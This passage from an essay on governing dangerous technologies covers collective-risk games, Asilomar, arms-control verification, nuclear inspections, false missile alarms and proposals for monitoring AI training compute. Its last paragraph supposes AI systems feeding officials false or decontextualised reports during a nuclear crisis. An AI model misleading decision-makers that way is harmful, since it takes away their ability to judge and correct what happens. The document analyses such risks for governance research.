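|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold known, loss uncertain | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain, loss known | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold and loss both uncertain | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain, but they did much worse when the threshold that triggered it was uncertain. The incentives explain why. When the threshold is known to be 150, a student who expects each of the others to buy 15 chips can save at most €6 by buying fewer, but will lose €15. Fear of that loss is enough to make students keep their promises, though in the two known-threshold groups that failed, one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

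When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range reduced the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment for a chip. An expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and earned them €0.20, though it was worth €2 to the ten students together. Each student therefore did better by leaving the expensive chips to others. On average, the students proposed a target of about 166 chips and pledged 158 between them, but bought about half as many.

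The same reasoning predicts how precise a warning has to be. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of $w$ chips, an expensive chip is worth buying for one's own sake if

$$\frac{15}{w}+0.05 \ge 1$$

which requires a range narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested several ranges around 150 and found that behaviour was highly sensitive near this kind of dividing line. No group succeeded with a range of 30 or 20 chips, but four in ten did with a range of 10.

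Real warnings usually arrive after people have begun to respond, or failed to. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) added a late warning of this kind to Milinski's game. The 240 participants played in groups of six, and each had $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute. Some groups knew that they needed $120 in total. The rest knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

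Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold from the start contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten for which it remained uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 raised the number only to four. A warning that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 raised the number to seven, though with ten groups in each condition, that improvement could still be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the more precise warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although this required just $22 from each person.

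These games leave out much of politics. No player represents an industry, faces an election or gains from another player's ruin, and players can lose only a modest sum of money. Even in the uncertain versions, players knew the possible range and the odds, whereas nobody knows that much about most new technologies. But governments can do things that the students could not, such as bargain for years or penalise those who stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions against outsiders, which would make joining worthwhile even when nobody knows where the danger begins. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that even minimal communication helped groups of three, seven and eleven people in a game of the same type.

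### Precaution without victims

Governments have sometimes limited a danger before it hurt anyone. Deudney lists bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed. No one had placed weapons there, and few military planners badly wanted to, so these bans fit Trager's view that powerful states accept limits on weapons they can do without.

The Asilomar meeting, which ended the suspension of recombinant DNA research in February 1975, is a better test, because the scientists who attended were eager to use the technique they were restricting. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten others published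 the letter that started the suspension, which covered only the riskiest kinds of work.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met for three and a half days at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while more dangerous experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed to postpone some experiments until better precautions existed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, and laboratories it funded had to follow them.

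All of this happened without a known victim, but the circumstances were favourable. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, their members knew one another, and most relied on public funding and hoped to publish their results. The pause lasted about eight months, and the scientists could then resume nearly all the work they had planned. They also feared that politicians would impose harsher rules if they did nothing. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT anyway.

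The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly expanding its weapons programme. The guidelines depended on NIH grants for enforcement, so they could not restrain that programme.

Asilomar is also not evidence that precaution prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than many participants had feared. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978.

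## Whether outsiders can observe the dangerous activity

The scientists at Asilomar knew a good deal about each other's work, but rival governments usually know much less. The longer they take to detect cheating, the harder it is to sustain restraint. A state can shorten this lag by letting inspectors in.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because the access a rival needs to check compliance can also show it how to attack. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view, since a state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access. Rivals who both arm could often have reached the same outcome by negotiation without paying for the weapons, and the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

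### When a deal is possible

In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. In every round, the two divide something worth 1. A first chooses between taking a costly action, such as an invasion or an arms build-up of its own, and offering B a share. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open its territory to monitoring and whether to accept. B can then pay $k$ for an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If B is closed, A has only its own spies and satellites and detects an attempt with probability $\tau_c$. If B is open, the probability rises to $\tau_o$. Once B succeeds, everyone knows, and A has to offer it a larger share from then on.

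Without a deal, B stays closed and keeps trying to arm, while A either tolerates this or takes its costly action. In a deal, B stops trying and A rewards it with a better offer. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. A deal that relies only on A's own intelligence is possible if

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda(W-V)-k$$

Here $S$ is what the deal saves the two sides together, $W$ is what B could expect once armed, $V$ is what B could expect if the deal collapsed, and $\delta$ is the weight on the next round, as before. The left side is the value at stake multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B could gain from one attempt.

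In an invented example, $\delta$ is 0.9, which makes the whole dispute worth 10. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten, and an armed B could expect 7.5. If A tolerated the attempts, B would expect about 3.0 and A about 6.4, with the rest wasted. With these numbers, B would keep to a deal only if A could detect at least 60 per cent of attempts. If each attempt cost 0.2, detecting 18 per cent would be enough.

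When A's intelligence falls short of this, B can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learn only whether B is arming, some level of imperfect monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. With very good monitoring, A would learn of cheating almost at once and be about as well placed to respond as if it had never signed.

The problem arises when inspectors also learn things that would help A in a war. B can always expel them and start arming, and in the example this option is worth about 3.4 to B. The deal must therefore leave B at least 3.4 and A at most 6.6. If the inspectors' knowledge would let A expect more than 6.6 from attacking, A would prefer to attack. Since A already expected 6.4 without a deal, a small military advantage could ruin the deal.

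So no deal is possible when A's own intelligence is too weak and B cannot safely give the access that would make up for it. The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman think a few would make little difference, but frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain, because A could punish B for cheating when B had complied.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of rivalry, which together account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to go everywhere, including the presidential palaces. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office that concealed the weapons also protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was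 helping his opponents plot against him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor because factories could switch from civil to military aircraft and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. France insisted on inspections for any limit on these forces. Britain refused because inspectors would discover how weak its own forces were, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

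The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but limited their long-range missiles in the 1972 SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then could count missiles in fixed silos. The medium-range missiles that the two countries agreed to destroy in 1987 were small and mobile, so a ban on them required inspections. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators eventually agreed to more limited inspections. At one factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

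The same states made deals on some weapons and not on others, so differences between states cannot explain the pattern. The 1987 case is harder to interpret, however. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they had come to believe that their armed forces were hiding waste and incompetence from them, rather than anything of military importance. The missiles had not become easier to see. Improving relations with Washington might also have produced a treaty anyway.

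### Telling weapons from civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two of the features introduced at the start, distinguishability and integration, to try to predict how severe this conflict between access and security will be for a given technology. A technology is easy to distinguish if its military version looks different from the civilian one, comes from different factories, is deployed differently, or takes a long time to convert from civilian use. If it is hard to distinguish, outsiders need more access to know whether a state is complying. A technology is highly integrated if it is cheap and has many uses, which makes inspectors who look at one use more likely to learn about others.

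They scored both features as high or low for 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform used since the Industrial Revolution. Five of these changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| Military use | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | In both |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, hypersonic vehicles | In three |
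| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | In many, either without inspections or with restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology | In one, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Anti-satellite weapons belong in the last row. The superpowers tried and failed to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. Checking what each spacecraft was for would have required inspections, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that these could reveal too much about other American systems.

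Vaynman co-wrote both studies but explains SALT I differently in this one. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. On this account, the missiles had become easier to identify, independently of any improvement in satellites. Both changes probably helped, but we cannot separate their effects because they happened in the same decade.

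Some cases fit the theory poorly. It predicts failure for modern biotechnology, but states agreed to ban biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count the ban as support because the convention has no working system of verification. That is a fair criticism of the convention, but it means they would have claimed support whether or not states had signed one. They also predict "modest" prospects for both middle rows, which is compatible with almost any result. The theory therefore makes a clear prediction in only seven episodes, and the researchers who devised it also did the scoring.

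Chemical weapons are an exception. Armies have few uses for them, but the chemical industry is large and present in almost every economy. Companies worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets, yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention includes demanding inspections, along with rules to protect those secrets. Commercial integration therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle to inspections than military integration.

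### What inspectors find in uranium

Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as one whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. An American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant but usually could not tell what it was doing without an inspection. Inspectors inside the plant can tell by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Power stations typically use uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons use uranium containing more than 90 per cent.

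Enrichment plants process a gaseous uranium compound. Small amounts escape, react with moisture in the air and settle on nearby surfaces as particles. Each particle has the same proportion of uranium-235 as the gas it came from. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure that proportion in individual particles. A particle enriched to 60 per cent is hard to explain if the plant's operators say they have never enriched uranium above 5 per cent.

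In 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found particles of highly enriched uranium at sites in Iran. Iran said they had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and the agency later concluded that the evidence mostly supported this. The particles were proof that somebody had enriched uranium, but it took further investigation to identify who.

Inspectors also need to know how much nuclear material there is. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material, comparing buildings with their declared designs, and installing cameras. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in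 highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

Speed matters because most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium is enriched enough for reactor fuel. At 4 per cent enrichment, a plant has done about two-thirds of the isotope separation work, and at 20 per cent about nine-tenths. The 2015 agreement with Iran therefore limited the country's stockpile of enriched uranium as well as capping enrichment at 3.67 per cent.

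Baker finds that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements have had no known major failures, although earlier systems did. Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the sites it had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb before the Gulf War. Governments then gave inspectors more authority to look for undeclared sites, often based on tips from intelligence agencies. The record since then is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because there have been only a few known attempts to cheat, and any that succeeded would have gone undetected.

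In *Governability-By-Design*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, C.K. (2025) calls the large gap in enrichment between civilian and weapons uses of uranium a happy accident. If natural uranium had been rich enough for weapons, the two uses would have been much harder to separate, and more states might have the bomb. Although the builders of the first bomb could hardly have planned this gap, C.K. suggests that developers of new technologies could deliberately choose designs that are easier to govern. C.K. admits that it is hard to predict which features will help, and that governments might have found another way to control nuclear weapons if uranium had been different.

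Humanity was probably lucky in the physics of uranium, but that physics explains only part of nuclear control. India, Israel and North Korea built their first weapons with plutonium, which they made in reactors without enriching uranium to weapon grade. To monitor this route, inspectors have to track used reactor fuel. They can do so because reactors are large and used fuel is highly radioactive, so both are hard to move unnoticed.

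### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, including those underground. Seismometers outside a country could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*, War on the Rocks).

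A rough calculation shows how much the four extra inspections would have helped. Suppose that outsiders could not identify 50 tremors a year, and that inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. The chance of their visiting the site of a single secret test would be 6 per cent with three inspections and 14 per cent with seven. If a government held ten secret tests in the year, the chance of their visiting at least one site would be 50 per cent with three inspections and 81 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. Even so, neither three nor seven inspections would have offered much protection against a single test, though seven would have made a long series considerably riskier for the government holding it.

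A secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote in the appendix to their article, identified the main Soviet worry as the risk that visits by American officials would reveal targets on Soviet territory and help the United States destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so it had more to lose if the Americans learned where its missiles were. It had accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where it had no such secrets. This suggests that it objected to what inspectors might see in the Soviet Union rather than to inspection itself.

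No seismologist could have said whether three or seven was the right number, because the answer depended on how much risk each government would accept. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that technical uncertainty also helped people who opposed a ban for other reasons. They could stress the most pessimistic assumptions about secret tests and demand near certainty. Kennedy could not ignore them because he needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

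The treaty of August 1963 covered only the tests that each side could detect from outside. Detection has improved greatly since then. An international network of about 300 stations now monitors for nuclear explosions, and it picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But the 1996 ban on all tests has still not come into force, which suggests that the difficulty of telling underground tests from earthquakes was not the only obstacle in 1963.

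### Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government began a major expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also produced vaccines and medicines. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

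In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and confiscated hospital records. The explanation was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people sometimes catch it from meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons laboratory, but some independent scientists found the Soviet account convincing.

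Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue from the victims. The damage was mainly in the chest, which indicated that people had inhaled the spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, led a team to the city. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind from the laboratory on the day of the release, and that animals had died further along the same line. The results, published in 1994, left little doubt about the source.

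The harm was visible within days, but outsiders took more than a decade to establish its cause, so it put much less pressure on the Soviet programme than it might have. By contrast, inspectors can sometimes prove what a secret enrichment plant has been doing before it has harmed anyone. Much of what outsiders learned about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came from people who had left. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the Soviet programme.

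Inspections might have helped, though they would have been harder than at nuclear sites. Daley points out that a fermenter, the vessel in which companies grow microbes, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector has no equivalent of the 90 per cent mark to measure, but can still ask whether a site's scale and safety equipment fit its stated purpose. British and American experts who visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 left convinced that the Soviet Union was violating the convention.

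Although these discoveries proved a huge violation, they did not persuade the United States to support stronger monitoring. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States opposed routine inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for similar reasons and to protect companies' commercial secrets. This supports the view that giving inspectors access conflicts with protecting a state's security.

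### Monitoring the computers that train AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, because it is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and AI will soon be in use almost everywhere. Their argument mainly concerns algorithms. An outsider might have to examine an AI system's inner workings to tell what it is for, and no army or company would want to reveal them. The chips that train frontier AI are easier to find, because a large data centre uses a lot of electricity, gives off a lot of heat, and gets its chips from a few suppliers.

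Baker argues that, with preparation, outsiders could verify limits on large-scale AI training about as well as inspectors have verified nuclear agreements. Nearly all states have disclosed the sites of their nuclear power plants, and the superpowers even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases, so states might disclose their data centres even if they would prefer not to. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than those that states already accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so governments could start with an incomplete system for AI and expand it later.

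For the argument to hold, engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without revealing the data or software on it, and governments must set up an initial system before they urgently need it. Baker thought in 2023 that states would accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they considered AI a less serious threat. The comparison shows that verification could be feasible, but not whether governments would want it enough to accept the cost and intrusion.

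*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides jointly watch the entrances of data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. This could show whether chips were entering or leaving, and the paper estimates that it would take less than two years to set up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that electricity use, heat and network traffic give some clues about what the chips are doing. But these clues are harder to interpret if a centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

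The hardest task may be to tell training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. *An International Agreement* proposes limiting how quickly chips can exchange data, since large-scale training depends on fast connections between them. If the monitoring body still couldn't be sure what some chips were doing, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, but far more services would be lost.

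*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter arrangement, in which inspectors visit randomly chosen racks of chips to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. If 1 per cent of the racks in a very large data centre had been tampered with, checking 100 would find at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and checking 300 would do so 95 per cent of the time. Such sampling can reveal large-scale cheating at modest cost if the inspectors have a complete list of data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would combine technical checks on and around the chips with information from staff, including through whistleblower programmes. The Soviet and Iraqi cases are a good reason to include information from staff.

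### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. He assumes that both governments value the warning this would give them, which may be false if one of them expects a lead in AI to be decisive.

His main worry is that the records needed to check compliance also reveal other things. The timing of training runs could show how often a laboratory experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing supply is. An analyst could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. AI makes such analysis more powerful, and a rival could store the data until it had better tools. A state that understands this will hand over less. Its rival then becomes less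 certain that the state is complying, and domestic critics demand stricter checks, which expose still more.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis raises both the chance of detecting a violation and the benefit the inspecting state could get from attacking or outcompeting the state it inspects. This makes a deal easier if the first effect is larger and harder if the second is. Daley shows convincingly that the second effect exists, but not that it is larger. The missile sensor of 1987 helped make a treaty possible because inspectors could use it to check one fact while learning little else.

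Daley wants to design AI monitoring in a similar way. Each channel would transmit only what is needed to judge compliance, and the monitored state could check what its rival had collected and kept. He cites early work that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six verification tasks, but warns that nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile government. He also recommends that governments and companies test the methods together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for monitoring nuclear tests, though it took them two decades.

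If inspectors discover a prohibited training run only after it has finished, the developer already has the model and may have copied it. Monitoring during the run would give other governments a chance to respond before the model is complete.

### Why computation is an imperfect measure

Even perfect monitoring of training would measure computation rather than what the resulting model can do. Developers have generally made models more capable by training them with more computation, but better methods reduce the computation needed. Researchers associated with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a limit was set, a developer could stay under it and produce a model that would originally have needed eight times the permitted amount.

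Daley adds that some models improve when they use more computation to answer a question, which can give them new abilities without another training run. What a model is trained on also matters. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Counting operations also cannot reveal what people do with a model after it is trained, including when its weights are open and anyone can copy it.

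Enrichment is a better measure than training computation because it describes the material itself. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent is as useful for a weapon today as it was in 1945. A limit on training computation would need regular revision, and each revision would give opponents another chance to argue that the monitoring was inadequate. Daley still defends computation as a measure for the near future, because a large training run requires so many chips and so much power that outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing it before the model is in use.

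Vaynman and Volpe, like Klyman and Piliero, propose restricting behaviour where governments cannot verify limits on the technology itself. Outsiders would then look for the effects of an attack instead of inspecting data centres. This avoids most of the conflict between access and security, but governments could respond only after the damage was done. They would also have to work out who was responsible, which took more than ten years at Sverdlovsk.

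## How fast harm arrives and how fast anyone can respond

Detecting a dangerous act helps only if there is still time to do something about it. A response can prevent a catastrophe if

$$T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{decide}}+T_{\text{act}}<T_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the event until the harm becomes irreversible. The terms on the left are the times people need to notice the event, choose a response and carry it out.

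The condition also applies to making rules. Governments have to recognise a kind of danger, agree on a limit and put it into force before the limit stops being useful, for instance because too many people already have the technology. A danger can leave plenty of time to make rules but hardly any to respond to a single event. A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, but governments had twelve years between the first atomic bomb and the first such missile in which they could have agreed on limits.

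### A few minutes to order retaliation

A missile fired from one continent at another takes about 30 minutes to arrive, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater. Missiles from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, radars in the 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning of long-range missiles, but only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off North America. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch later raised the warning of long-range missiles to between 25 and 30 minutes, according to the same collection.

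No defence can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so the main response is to retaliate. Time is short because the attacker can destroy missiles in fixed silos. A government that plans to launch on warning would fire those missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads land. Officers need several minutes to assess the warning and reach the US president, who can give the order alone, and several more to transmit the order and launch the missiles. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff and later became defence secretary, wrote that this left the president three to seven minutes to decide.

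Launching on warning also shortens the time for discovering a mistake. If the president waited for the warheads to land, a false alarm would become obvious within about half an hour, because nothing would explode. Under launch on warning, somebody has to catch the error within minutes, because nobody can recall a missile. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s when launching under attack became part of American war plans. He thought earlier practice had put more weight on confirming that an attack was real.

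### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared as a real one on screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. It also appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician had inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive disputes this and says that test software got into the live display in a way NORAD could never reproduce.

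Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, is a White House military aide's covering note to a secret memo in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the alarm to President Carter. A senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency discussion one level below the one that includes the president. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed contradictions, because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars that should have detected the missiles showed none. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes and did not call the president. Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear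 war, though he was not on board.

Accounts of the alarm contradict each other. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert, while the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to a later release by the National Security Archive, eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he and the Union of Concerned Scientists agree that the alarm ended because sensors did not confirm the attack.

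The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. In Gates's account, William Odom, who wrote the covering note, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed this on 9 November, but contemporary accounts put that alarm in mid-morning. A night call better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip began replacing zeros with 2s in the count of incoming missiles, so Gates may have merged the two events.

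In June 1980, a fault caused a false warning from NORAD, and bomber crews started their engines. They did so again three days later when engineers reproduced the fault. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that tension was high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system now reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

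Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellites. The ground radars, which were more reliable but would have detected real missiles some minutes later than the satellites, showed nothing unusual. Investigators eventually attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite had registered as rocket exhaust.

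Soviet leaders probably would not have launched even if Petrov, who is often credited with saving the world, had reported a real attack. His judgement was good, but he was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the system passed its warnings up the chain automatically. More senior officers would also have seen only five missiles and no confirmation from radar. The leaders may not have planned to retaliate on a satellite warning alone.

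### What a false alarm can show

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data at every step. Brown drew a similar conclusion from the 1979 false alarm. But Scott Sagan argued that the same faults could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

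A coincidence with a missile test was quite possible. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles in an exercise, and one missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that officials called a conference and ended it five minutes later, once they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

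Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, none of which led to a launch. Like the 81 years without nuclear war, this record is weak evidence of how reliable the safeguards were. Even if each conference had carried a one in ten chance of causing a launch, there would have been a 66 per cent chance that all four ended safely. The details of how people caught the errors are better evidence, and they suggest that independent sensors mattered more than individual heroism.

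Political tension changes what a sensible officer should believe about an alarm. Four false alarms in 18 months is about one every 137 days, or a 0.7 per cent chance of a false alarm on any given day. Suppose a real attack would always set off the alarm. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 per cent, the same alarm has a 58 per cent chance of being real. Officers in 1979 were right to doubt their screens, but equally careful officers could reach the opposite conclusion in a crisis. They would then depend even more on a second kind of sensor.

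### Ways to buy time

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, in 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1976 agreement covered urgent messages known as NUCFLASH, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published that agreement for the first time.

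Hotlines can help a great deal in a crisis that lasts for days. They are less useful during a missile warning, because a government that had attacked would also deny it. Advance notice of launches is better, since it lets officers recognise a harmless rocket when it appears, provided the notice reaches them. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators and led President Yeltsin to activate his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

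A government can gain much more time by making sure its weapons can survive an attack. If it has submarines that the enemy can't find, it can wait for warheads to land, check who sent them, and retaliate hours or days later. The United States keeps about half of its deployed long-range warheads on submarines, so it could retaliate without launching its silo-based missiles on warning. Critics want to take those missiles off high alert. Defenders of the current policy reply that a government might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis, which could look like preparation for an attack.

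Weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody is left to order their launch. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the sensors and command posts on the ground early in an attack. Airborne command posts are one remedy. Another is Perimeter, a Soviet system that could let a few officers in a bunker order a strike if nuclear explosions had occurred and they had lost contact with their leaders. Such a system reduces the pressure on leaders to launch before they are sure of an attack, because retaliation no longer depends on their survival. But it also means a few officers and a partly automatic system could start a nuclear war by mistake.

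### AI and decisions under pressure

Governments already use AI to process some of the information that leaders would see in a crisis. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (October 2026), Slovic and Lin argue that today's systems could contribute to a nuclear war even with people formally in charge. AI could supply false or misleading reports, or accurate ones without their context, faster than officials can understand them. Officials would also have ordinary human weaknesses, such as psychic numbing, which Slovic has studied for decades.

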